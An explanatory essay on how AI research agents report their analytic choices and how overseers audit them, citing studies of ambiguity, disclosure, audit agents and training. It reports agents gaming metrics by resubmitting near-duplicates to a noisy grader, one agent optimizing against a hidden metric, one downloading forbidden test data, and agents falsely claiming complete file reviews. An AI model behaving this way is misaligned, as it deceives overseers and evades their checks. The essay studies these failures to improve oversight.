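The longer an agent builds on a guess, the more work it has to redo if the guess is wrong. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point in the run. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

| Missing information | Supplied at 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
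|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, tool-use tasks | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, code repair | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about the data source stays useful until about halfway. The tool-use tasks support the claim about goals, but in the code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal very late still did much better than those that never learned it. In the tool-use tasks, the advantage from learning the data source at the halfway point is three percentage points, or about one of the 28 combinations of task and model. In a third set of tasks, agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference. These results suggest that earlier is better, but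 they don't establish a precise deadline.

The models did not ask questions early on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, with the first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its 100 sessions, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in its 100 sessions. All three are old models, but a designer can avoid the problem with any model by requiring questions about the estimand and the main outcome before the agent writes its plan. Questions about an outlier cutoff can wait, because the agent can change the cutoff in one line of code.

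### What agents do when the task is ambiguous

All of this assumes that the agent notices there is something to ask. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this on machine-learning tasks from which they had removed one essential detail. In 51 tasks, the missing detail was which quantity to predict (the target). For a task about bicycle rentals, they renamed the rental count "val_1", added a decoy column called "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked for a prediction of "value". In 61 other tasks, they kept the target but removed the scoring metric.

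Five agents predicted the wrong target in 39% to 63% of the first group of tasks. Guessing between two plausible columns would produce roughly the same error rate, so these figures are weak evidence about the agents' skill. The more important finding is that they guessed, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the bicycle task when it assumed that the two columns were casual and registered riders and predicted their sum.

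Stoisser and colleagues then checked whether each agent had noticed the missing target and what it told the user.

| Agent | Trace explicitly names the ambiguity | Final answer states the choice | Final answer invites a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 50% | 0% |

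The middle column counts answers in which the agent stated its choice without inviting a correction. Many of the agents disclosed what they had done only by naming the data column they predicted. A reader can't tell from "I predicted val_1" that val_2 was just as plausible. A user who knew the data well might catch the mistake, but anyone else would see an ordinary description of the method.

The agents did worse when the metric was missing. None explicitly named the problem in its trace, and only GPT-5.4 stated its choice of metric in the final answer, which it did in 18% of runs. An agent can train a model without knowing the metric, so it doesn't have to notice that the metric is missing.

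When the agents could ask one question and got a truthful answer, wrong-target submissions fell from 63% to 24% for GPT-5.4 and from 39% to 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. How often they asked depended heavily on the prompt. A permissive prompt said only that the agent could ask one question. A conservative prompt told it to ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the prompt and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell shows how often the agent asked when the task was ambiguous, then how often it asked when nothing was missing.

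| Agent | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |

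With the permissive prompt, most agents asked questions almost regardless of need, often about style. The conservative prompt worked well for the two Gemini models on missing targets but badly for most agents on missing metrics. The poor results may be partly due to its wording, which told agents to ask only when they couldn't proceed. An agent can nearly always finish a task that contains a judgment call, so this rule excludes the questions an overseer would most want. It might be better to tell agents to ask when two reasonable readings would lead to different work, though nobody seems to have tested this on these tasks.

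These were artificial gaps in otherwise well-specified tasks, so the rates don't measure how often agents misread real requests. All five models also have successors.

### Underspecified questions to deep research agents

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long reports with sources. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfying answer. Their original questions most often left out the scope (such as the period or population), the precise technical term, or their preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. The table gives the range across the benchmarks after they removed as much of this detail as they could.

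| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Scores for how well the answers met the original need fell by 26% to 65%. One question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. The sources still supported the claims about as well as before, so an overseer who checked only the citations would have missed the problem.

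Some of the silent answers here were not failures, because a question without a stated population is often a legitimate, broader question, and an agent that answers it has done what the user asked. The scoring counts such an answer as a loss because it compares the answer with the original question.

In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm, because Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. A stated assumption also can't improve the answer it appears in. It helps the reader see that the answer is about the wrong thing, which the scores didn't measure.

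Agents may notice ambiguities without raising them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification by default. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less. A research agent has usually read a great deal by the time it faces a judgment call, so it may help to add a separate step, before any analysis, in which the agent only identifies which parts of the task have more than one reasonable reading.

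### Keeping track of unasked questions

An agent may list its questions and still not ask all of them. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied agents that turn vague requests, such as "rank the products", into database queries. When they told an agent to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers it became confident and started writing the query, without deciding that the remaining questions were unnecessary.

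Forcing the agent to ask more questions, by raising its target from two to ten, increased accuracy from 65% to 89%, but about half of the questions at the higher target were about unimportant details or things the user couldn't answer. Li and colleagues instead moved the list out of the agent's working text and into a pool that the agent had to empty before submitting, by asking each question or explicitly dropping it. The agent could also add new questions. On the same tasks, the share of real ambiguities it asked about rose from 81% to 88%, with about one extra question per task. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks and fell slightly on the other.

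Accuracy is a poor guide here because a guess can be right. The agent with no special instructions answered 74% of these tasks correctly, but in more than half of those it had failed to ask about at least one ambiguity that the answer depended on. An overseer can't tell such an answer from a well-founded one unless the agent says what it assumed. The pool could also help with this if the agent recorded each dropped question in the decision log with the answer it had assumed, since the log would then contain a list of assumptions for the final report.

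### Showing the overseer more than one analysis

The agent also has to present the alternatives in a form that people use. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the most direct test of this, with 48 participants who knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each participant considered whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses based on expert analysts' choices, with results that ranged from negative to positive.

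Participants first stated their best guess and how uncertain they were. For one question, they then saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw several analyses side by side in a chart that showed which choices had produced each result. Half the participants saw three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest results) and half saw all nine. Afterward, they stated their beliefs again, with the results no longer on screen.

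The main measure was the weight that people gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. When participants saw several analyses, the denominator was the distance from their starting point to the extreme they had moved toward.

| Effect of seeing several analyses instead of one | Estimate | Interval |
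|---|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance from the middle result, in standardized units | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Time spent reading | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 |
| Difficulty of the material, on a nine-point scale | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Difficulty caused by the presentation | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Productive mental effort | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |

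People clearly relied less on an extreme result when they could see others. The comparison somewhat overstates the chart's benefit, because the single analysis was always the most misleading of the nine. If an agent happened to report a typical result, it would mislead people less, so showing alternatives would help less. The researchers disclosed that they excluded some very large and very small weights, which was not in their plan.

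Seeing several defensible analyses that disagreed about the direction of an effect barely changed how uncertain people said they were. Their stated range widened by about 2% of the scale, and the interval for that estimate includes zero. Some said they had widened their range, but others settled on the middle result, looked for the one correct analysis, or, in one case, chose the analysis closest to what they already believed. An agent therefore shouldn't rely on a chart alone to convey uncertainty. It should also say in words which choice changes the conclusion.

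Showing nine analyses instead of three reduced the weight on extremes by a further 0.08. People found nine harder to understand and reported slightly less productive effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a small sample may be a good compromise. That is sensible, but each group had only 24 people, so any of these differences could be due to chance. Three analyses are at least quicker to read, and an agent can put the rest behind a link.

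Two-thirds of the participants preferred the version with several analyses. Some wanted the agent to say which one it recommended, so that they could follow its advice or see what it had rejected. Reports should include this recommendation, since an overseer who gets three results without one has to choose among them alone.

### A model disclosure

In the two-model example, the agent reported only that Model A misbehaved twice as often as Model B, with p = 0.002. It could have written this instead:

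> On the same 200 prompts, the judge flagged 30% of Model A's answers and 20% of Model B's. Correcting for the judge's errors gives 28.6% and 14.3%, so A appears to misbehave twice as often. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models, which I have not checked. If it wrongly flags 20% of A's acceptable answers instead of 10%, A's rate is 16.7% and the gap nearly disappears. Hand-labeling 100 of A's answers would test that assumption. I also chose the significance test after seeing a result. An unpaired test gave p = 0.02, which missed my threshold of 0.01 for five behaviors. I then noticed that both models had answered the same prompts and ran a paired test, which suits this design better and gave p = 0.002.

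Here is a boilerplate version of similar length:

> Model A misbehaved about twice as often as Model B (28.6% vs 14.3%, p = 0.002). We evaluated both models on the same 200 prompts with an automated judge and corrected the rates for measurement error. We used a paired significance test and accounted for multiple comparisons. The results may depend on the judge's accuracy and on our analytic choices, and other reasonable choices could give different estimates. Future work could test a wider range of prompts, judges and statistical methods.

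Every statement in the boilerplate is true, and it mentions the judge, the correction, the paired test and the five comparisons. But the safety team can't learn from it that an earlier test had missed the threshold, or that one unchecked assumption accounts for most of the gap. The low p-value doesn't show that the assumption is correct, because both tests compare flags, and a judge biased against Model A will produce extra flags very consistently.

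For each important choice, the better version gives the numerical result under the alternative, such as "an unpaired test gave p = 0.02", and names a check that would help settle the doubt. If the agent had already seen a result when it made the choice, the better version also gives the timing of the choice. It leaves out the software library and the rule for unreadable outputs, which the team can find in the log. An overseer can spot most boilerplate by asking whether a sentence would be just as true in a report on a different study, as "Readers should interpret the findings with appropriate caution" would be.

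## Checking the disclosure against what the agent did

The better of those two disclosures is easy to trust because the agent admits an unchecked assumption and an awkward p-value. But an agent that admits two choices may have left out a third, and the safety team can only find out by comparing the report with the run. Another AI system will usually make that comparison, so the team also needs to know how often that system is wrong.

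### The audit in order

1. **Extract the choices from the code and trace before opening the report.** An auditor that starts from the agent's account may check only what the account mentions. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce papers with the help of checklists from the papers' authors. The checklists helped them decide what to run on a limited budget, but could also keep them on the path the authors had declared and away from problems elsewhere in the code. One agent that had no checklist traced the values in a table back to the datasets and inspected the code that had generated them.
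2. **Match each choice to the report.** The auditor marks it as stated, stated too vaguely to reconstruct, stated wrongly or missing. ForkSCOPE, the system that Balaji and colleagues built, automates extraction and matching for final scripts, but the auditor also needs the trace to find analyses that the agent dropped.
3. **Judge which choices are material.** If the agent tested the alternatives, its log has the answer. Otherwise the auditor lists the defensible alternatives and ranks the choices by how much they might matter.
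4. **Rerun a sample with other options.** The auditor changes one choice at a time, beginning with the top of the ranking. It should also rerun a few choices picked at random from those it ranked as harmless. If one in ten of these changes the conclusion, the ranking has probably missed several more.
5. **Send what stays unclear to a person.** Whether an alternative is defensible, or answers the same question, is often a matter for an expert. The person should get the lines of code, the sentence from the report and the result under each option.

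Rerunning the agent's code can't replace these checks, because it shows only whether the same numbers come out, not whether the report describes the code accurately. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 reports and their code, all produced by AutoSOTA, a system that searches for improvements to AI models. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 cases, but in eight of those it did not do what the report described. A rerun alone would have passed all eight, while comparing the code with the report caught seven of them.

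A failed rerun isn't evidence of a false report either. One of the reports gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but the auditor got only 30.66 because the file meant to hold the model's weights contained a web page. The auditor recorded this as "blocked" rather than "mismatched", and overseers should insist on the distinction. Shen and colleagues had already set aside 92 other AutoSOTA projects as impossible to verify, mostly because data or model files were unavailable.

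Overseers can save everything needed for an audit if they run the agent themselves, but they often can't get it when they receive somebody else's report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 AI scientist systems, found that 83% came with released code but only 38% with random seeds or execution traces.

### Disclosure recall and precision

An audit gives two scores:

disclosure recall = material choices the report states correctly / all material choices in the run

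disclosure precision = material choices the report states correctly / all choices the report presents as judgment calls

Suppose the auditor finds 40 choices in a run and shows by rerunning that five are material. The report presents eight choices as judgment calls. Four of the eight are material, but the report describes one of them wrongly, so three count as correct disclosures. Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/8, or about 38%.

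An agent could raise its recall to 100% by listing all 40 choices correctly, but its precision would fall to 12.5% and the overseer would have to find the material ones. An agent that disclosed only one material choice would have perfect precision but 20% recall. So a developer who tracks only one score will probably get an agent that either lists too many immaterial choices or omits material ones.

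Graders also have to agree on what counts as stating a choice. A lenient grader would give the boilerplate version of the two-model report credit for mentioning the correction, the paired test and the multiple comparisons. A strict grader would give it no credit, because it doesn't tell the reader what result the alternative would have produced. The strict rule suits overseers better, since vague statements seem to be more common in agents' reports than outright omissions.

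Recall comes out too high if the auditor overlooks the same choices as the agent. Two auditors working separately can provide a rough check, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one finds six material choices, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's six, so its five are probably about half of the total, which would be ten. The two lists contain only eight different choices, so about two are still missing. This estimate assumes that the auditors miss things independently. Two copies of one model will tend to miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low.

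### Planted forks

A developer can plant a fork by building a task around a choice whose effect is known in advance. The developer then gives the task to the agent and checks whether the agent's report states the choice. Because the effect is already known, nobody has to estimate what the agent should have disclosed.

The task needs a matching version in which the same choice makes no difference. In an invented example, a trial has 400 patients on a drug and 400 on a placebo, and 100 patients across the two groups never came back for examination. The agent can exclude those 100 from the analysis or count them as failures.

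| | Missing patients (drug, placebo) | Success rates if dropped | Success rates if counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fork | 80, 20 | 75% and 60% | 60% and 57% |
| Twin | 40, 60 | 75% and 60% | 67.5% and 51% |

An agent that drops patients with missing data reports the same main finding from both datasets. In the first, the drug's advantage almost disappears under the other rule and is no longer statistically significant, so the report should state the rule beside the claim. In the second, the advantage remains under the other rule, so recording the choice in the log is enough. An agent that highlights the rule in both reports has learned to mention missing data without finding out whether it matters.

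An agent shouldn't earn full credit just for mentioning the rule. Yang and colleagues warn against judging integrity by looking for disclaimers rather than by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An agent that notes the missing patients in a limitations section but still claims a 15-point benefit fails that test.

Developers can test auditors in a similar way, by planting faults in finished work. *CrossAudit* (2026), which describes a system where one company's AI audits another's, reports a test with 30 synthetic pieces of work, 10 clean and 20 with a total of 43 planted defects. The test was supposed to be sealed so that no auditor could see the answers. But the rule meant to keep the answer key out of the project's files pointed to the wrong place, and anyone could have rebuilt the key from the public program that generated the defects. An AI from a second company found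 the problem, and the project withdrew its claim that the test was sealed. Anyone who plants forks should keep both the answers and the generator where neither the agent nor the auditor can read them.

Even in a well-sealed test, if the planted fork looks artificial, an agent may recognize the test and disclose more than it normally would. Forks copied from real studies, with the names and numbers changed, are harder to spot.

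### Detecting the four faults

Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing a project's logs and code. For each of the four faults they studied, they assembled 200 projects by AI scientists, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so they added them by hand. To plant a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and altered the logs to match. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

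| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Caught / false alarms | Accuracy, with logs and code | Caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% / 52% | 72.5% | 87% / 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 47% / 56% | 80.0% | 83% / 22% |
| Flattering metrics | 49.0% | 42% / 44% | 73.5% | 76% / 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 32% / 25% | 70.0% | 67% / 27% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the auditor learned almost nothing from most of the papers. It flagged leakage more often in papers without it than in papers with it. The logs and code helped the auditor judge every fault, but selective reporting remained the hardest, at 70% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

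Half of these projects were at fault, which is convenient for a test but misleading about everyday use. If a share *b* of all reports has a fault, and the auditor catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose one report in ten involves selective reporting. With logs and code, the auditor's results for 1,000 reports would be:

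| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 selective reports | 67 | 33 |
| 900 other reports | 243 | 657 |

Only 67 of the 310 flags (about 22%) are right, compared with 71% of the same auditor's flags in the balanced test. An overseer who treated each flag as a finding would wrongly accuse more than three agents for every one they accused correctly. To make half the flags right at this base rate, the auditor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 27% to about 7%.

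The flags are still useful for deciding what to read. A person who checks only flagged reports will find that about one in five is selective, compared with one in ten among all reports. The absence of a flag is less reassuring than it seems, since 33 of the 690 unflagged reports are selective. The person can check flagged reports quickly if the auditor has to attach its evidence to each flag.

Shen and colleagues had the same trouble in practice. They adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor to look for mismatches between reports and code, a job it wasn't designed for, and ran it on their 96 projects with a newer model. It caught all 28 projects that had a mismatch, but its 31% accuracy implies it flagged 94 of the 96. Their own system breaks each report into claims, links each claim to the code that should support it, and then looks for mismatches. It caught 23 of the 28 with 16 false alarms,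 so 59% of its flags were right.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

An auditor can also check a report number by number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that when an agent's records don't support a number in its paper, the agent usually hasn't made the number up, at least in the papers from *Into the Unknown*, most of which had failed their integrity check. The researchers labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they removed settings and extraction errors, 211 results remained, and 53 of them lacked support. Of those 53, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Adjusted for how the researchers drew the sample, that share is 81%.

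Agents reported a standard deviation as an average error, and a baseline's score as the new method's score. One gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, which matched a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. Another reported a single run's result as the average of three. This last kind of error matters most here, because it can hide a choice of which run to report. The other six numbers appeared in no file, but the agents didn't necessarily invent them, since they may have computed the values without saving them.

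Searching the files for a reported number rarely catches unsupported numbers, and it accepted 87% to 95% of them. An agent's output contains so many values that nearly any number will match one. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for numbers they had deliberately made wrong, they found 88% of them somewhere in the output.

Their own checker also looks at the words around the number. Let *C* be the set of content words near the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words in the label, line and file name of a matching result. The score is

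|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

If *C* has four words, *E* has five and they share three, they have six different words between them and the score is 3 / (√6 × √4) = 0.61. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly wrong values, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every wrong value, so that a coincidental match is unlikely to pass.

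Human labelers agreed with 78 of the 85 certificates, or 92%. The tradeoff is that the checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that people could trace. In the held-out papers, 57% of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable, so an overseer who read "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more than half the time.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence, had the opposite weakness. It recognized nearly all of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. On the claims held back from tuning, the checker and the model accepted the same 52 numbers, and 51 of those were right. An overseer could let through the numbers that both accept and spend time on the rest. Preventing the errors would take even less work, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert results into the paper directly from their files instead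 of retyping them, which would have prevented most of the misattributions they saw.

### Audit agents

On a long project, an overseer needs to be able to ask questions. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every step. Separate audit agents use those checkpoints to answer a scientist's questions, such as why the system ran an analysis, where in the code it made a choice, or what evidence supports a claim.

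A read-only audit agent can search files and run shell commands but has no tools for editing files or fetching web pages. A second type can also run new analyses, but it writes them to a separate folder and can't change the original record. Anyone copying the read-only design should also lock the files, because shell commands can write to them.

The audit agents found problems that the scientists had missed. In a genetics project, the system had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes whose names begin with the same letters, so it counted every gene starting with "CD" as one family. This undermined the conclusion of a whole round of work. In the same project, an audit agent rechecked a finding that a certain class of genes was easier to target with drugs. The original analysis had used several definitions of "easier to target"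 and had not adjusted for how thoroughly each gene had been studied. When the audit agent used a single definition and made that adjustment, only the link with small-molecule drugs held up.

In another project, the system downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers then restored the checkpoint from before that round, blocked the source and resumed the work, so they lost only the rounds after the checkpoint.

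Queen and colleagues also tested audit agents on planted errors. They took 50 claims from a report, corrupted 25 and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of flagged claims that were false, and equals 1 if both are perfect. F1 was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's trace and 0.268 with only the report.

Here too, half the claims were false. In a report with one false claim out of 50, if the auditor catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones, only about 36% of its flags will be right. Most of the corruptions also contradicted the record, and a contradiction is easier to notice than an omission. One corruption imitated an omission. The researchers deleted a general-purpose coding agent's warning, in its report, that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to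 evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion. The evidence was in the trace, but scattered across separate experiments.

In one study, eight machine-learning researchers had up to an hour to find 36 errors planted in a paper. Four had only the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| Average per person | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
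|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The comparison favors the audit agent because the first group was not allowed to use AI tools, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the checkpoints and how much from having an AI read the code. The second group still found fewer than one in ten of the planted errors.

### Asking the agent in the middle of a run

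Audits usually come after the work is done, but Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, also questions its research agents while they work. In each run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, each scored on a hidden metric and ranked on a leaderboard. To check on an agent without disturbing it, the researchers copy its conversation at some point in the run and ask the copy what it is working on. Another model then scores the answer and the agent's behavior from 0 (the agent is pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (it is pursuing what the researchers wanted).

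In one run, the agents had to teach a model combinations of invented concepts. Scores rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but drops in the check-in scores led to a different view of some agents. One had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had given up on the public metric to optimize directly against the hidden one. A third had decided the hidden metric was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

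That behavior became the agents' entire strategy in a second run, where they had to gather evidence for a blog post about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers. A language model graded the drafts. The agents worked out that its grades were noisy and resubmitted the same text until it scored higher. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. When the researchers told them to do better science, the agents stuck to the original instruction to maximize the score. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have encouraged this because it fixed the conclusion in advance.

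Check-ins also found good work. The researcher had given up on a repeat of the blog-post run, but one agent, restarted with an empty memory, had begun collecting real data from a research forum. It went back to optimizing for the score after it lost first place. In a third run, about planting hidden behaviors that survive further training, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests. Arcadia Impact considers this its most successful run by far. But the agents' descriptions of their work became so full of private shorthand that the researchers struggled to verify the work.

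The answers are weak evidence. A model can lie, and even a sincere answer is shaped by what the model expects the questioner to want. The question can also change the answer, because an agent learns from being asked whether it would behave differently without a competition that somebody suspects it would. Since the researchers found these episodes by looking where the scores fell, nobody knows how many agents gamed the metric and still gave reassuring answers.

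The check-ins were valuable because the researchers could compare them with the submissions. Ten near-duplicate submissions in a row are evidence regardless of what the agent says about them. An overseer should audit the trace even when the agent gives a good answer, using the check-in to find the relevant part. A disagreement between the check-in and the trace should interest the overseer more than either alone.

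### Who checks the auditor

AI auditors can disagree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers with the same instructions and criteria as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. Astra had passed six of them, while Opus 5.5 passed 12. Both were highly consistent when they graded the same paper again, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right. The two ran in different software, which may explain part of the gap, and no human expert has determined which was more accurate.

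A judge can also rate a paper too highly because a few of its numbers are correct. Astra rated Opus 5.5's papers about as highly as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker could certify only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked mainly at headline figures, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly.

People can't simply take over the checking when there is too much to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how investigators used AI agents to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigators tried to check the agents' work by hand, but the agents had written over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to follow. The investigators admit that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents,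 and they expect some errors remain.

An overseer in that position can at least estimate the auditor's error rate by having a person recheck a random sample of its verdicts. If the person rechecks 30 and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 verdicts with no mistakes. The sample should include reports that the auditor passed, because a reviewer who looks only at flags will never see the problems the auditor missed.

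## Training agents to disclose their choices

Auditing catches omissions one report at a time. A developer who can train the agent might prevent them, but ordinary training may be partly why agents leave choices out of their reports.

### Why ordinary training may teach omission

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a grader (a person or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A grader that sees only the finished report will reward reports that look right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the errors left after such training will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

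Suppose an untrained agent makes 50 arithmetic slips, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 material decisions that it doesn't disclose, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers catch half of the flaws overall. If training removes each kind of flaw in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 slips and 45 undisclosed decisions remain. The reports now have half as many flaws, but reviewers catch only 9 of the 50, or 18%, so a clean review is much weaker evidence that a report is sound.

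All of this can happen without the agent intending to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues worry about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, where agents may soon help judge whether their own successors are safe. They call the most dangerous parts of this work hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photo contains a bus is also fuzzy, but it is much easier to supervise than deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behavior in the world.

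Tasks that look clear-cut can contain fuzzy subtasks. An agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. A reviewer who sees a tidy table of results won't think about most of these judgment calls. Training on the AI review that Miao and colleagues used would have given roughly equal rewards to agents with opposing conclusions, and it would not have taught either side to disclose its choices.

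Learning from human examples has a similar problem. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to do open-ended research, points out that notebooks, code histories and peer reviews often omit the alternatives to a decision or rationalize it afterward. An agent that imitates these records will learn to do the same.

Bowkis and colleagues ran no experiment, but evidence from other work fits their argument. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers also checked which files the models had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread.

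| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs |
|---|---|
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 (20%) |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 (28%) |
| Claimed to have read everything | 409 (53%) |

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested, for why agents fail to disclose gaps in their work. Graders may rate a report that admits a gap below one that claims to be complete, so that training punishes disclosure. Or the training tasks may have been so short that agents always did the work they reported, so training never taught them the difference between finishing and saying they had finished. A better grader would address the first problem, and longer, more tedious training tasks would address the second.

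Rewarding agents for admitting failure on a few special tasks may not be enough to make them admit it on others. After its o3 model made false claims about its actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. We don't know what the rate would have been without the earlier training, but the habit of admitting failure clearly hadn't spread to long reviews that were possible to finish.

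### Two remedies, and a case that avoids the problem

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents on work that people can't grade well. One is generalization, which means training agents on a similar task that is easier to grade and relying on the skill to transfer. For example, a developer who wants agents to design good honesty tests might train them to predict the results of existing ones. But a developer who can't grade the real task can't check whether the skill transferred.

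The other is scalable oversight, the use of AI assistance or a structured procedure to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has only one decisive point left to settle. Experts will still disagree about some of those points. The procedure also has to combine the answers, which is hard when they share assumptions. Ten papers that rest on the same untested theory provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

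They briefly mention a more modest measure, requiring agents to point reviewers to important decision points. They expect such improvements to be insufficient because human judgment is limited however good the interface is. That seems right for the hardest questions in alignment. But an overseer who knows which significance test an agent chose can usually judge the choice, so disclosure may be more useful in ordinary research than in the cases that concern them most.

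Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) avoided the problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by fixing the tests in advance. They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty, each with several public benchmarks. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then invented training methods to reduce one fault at a time, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

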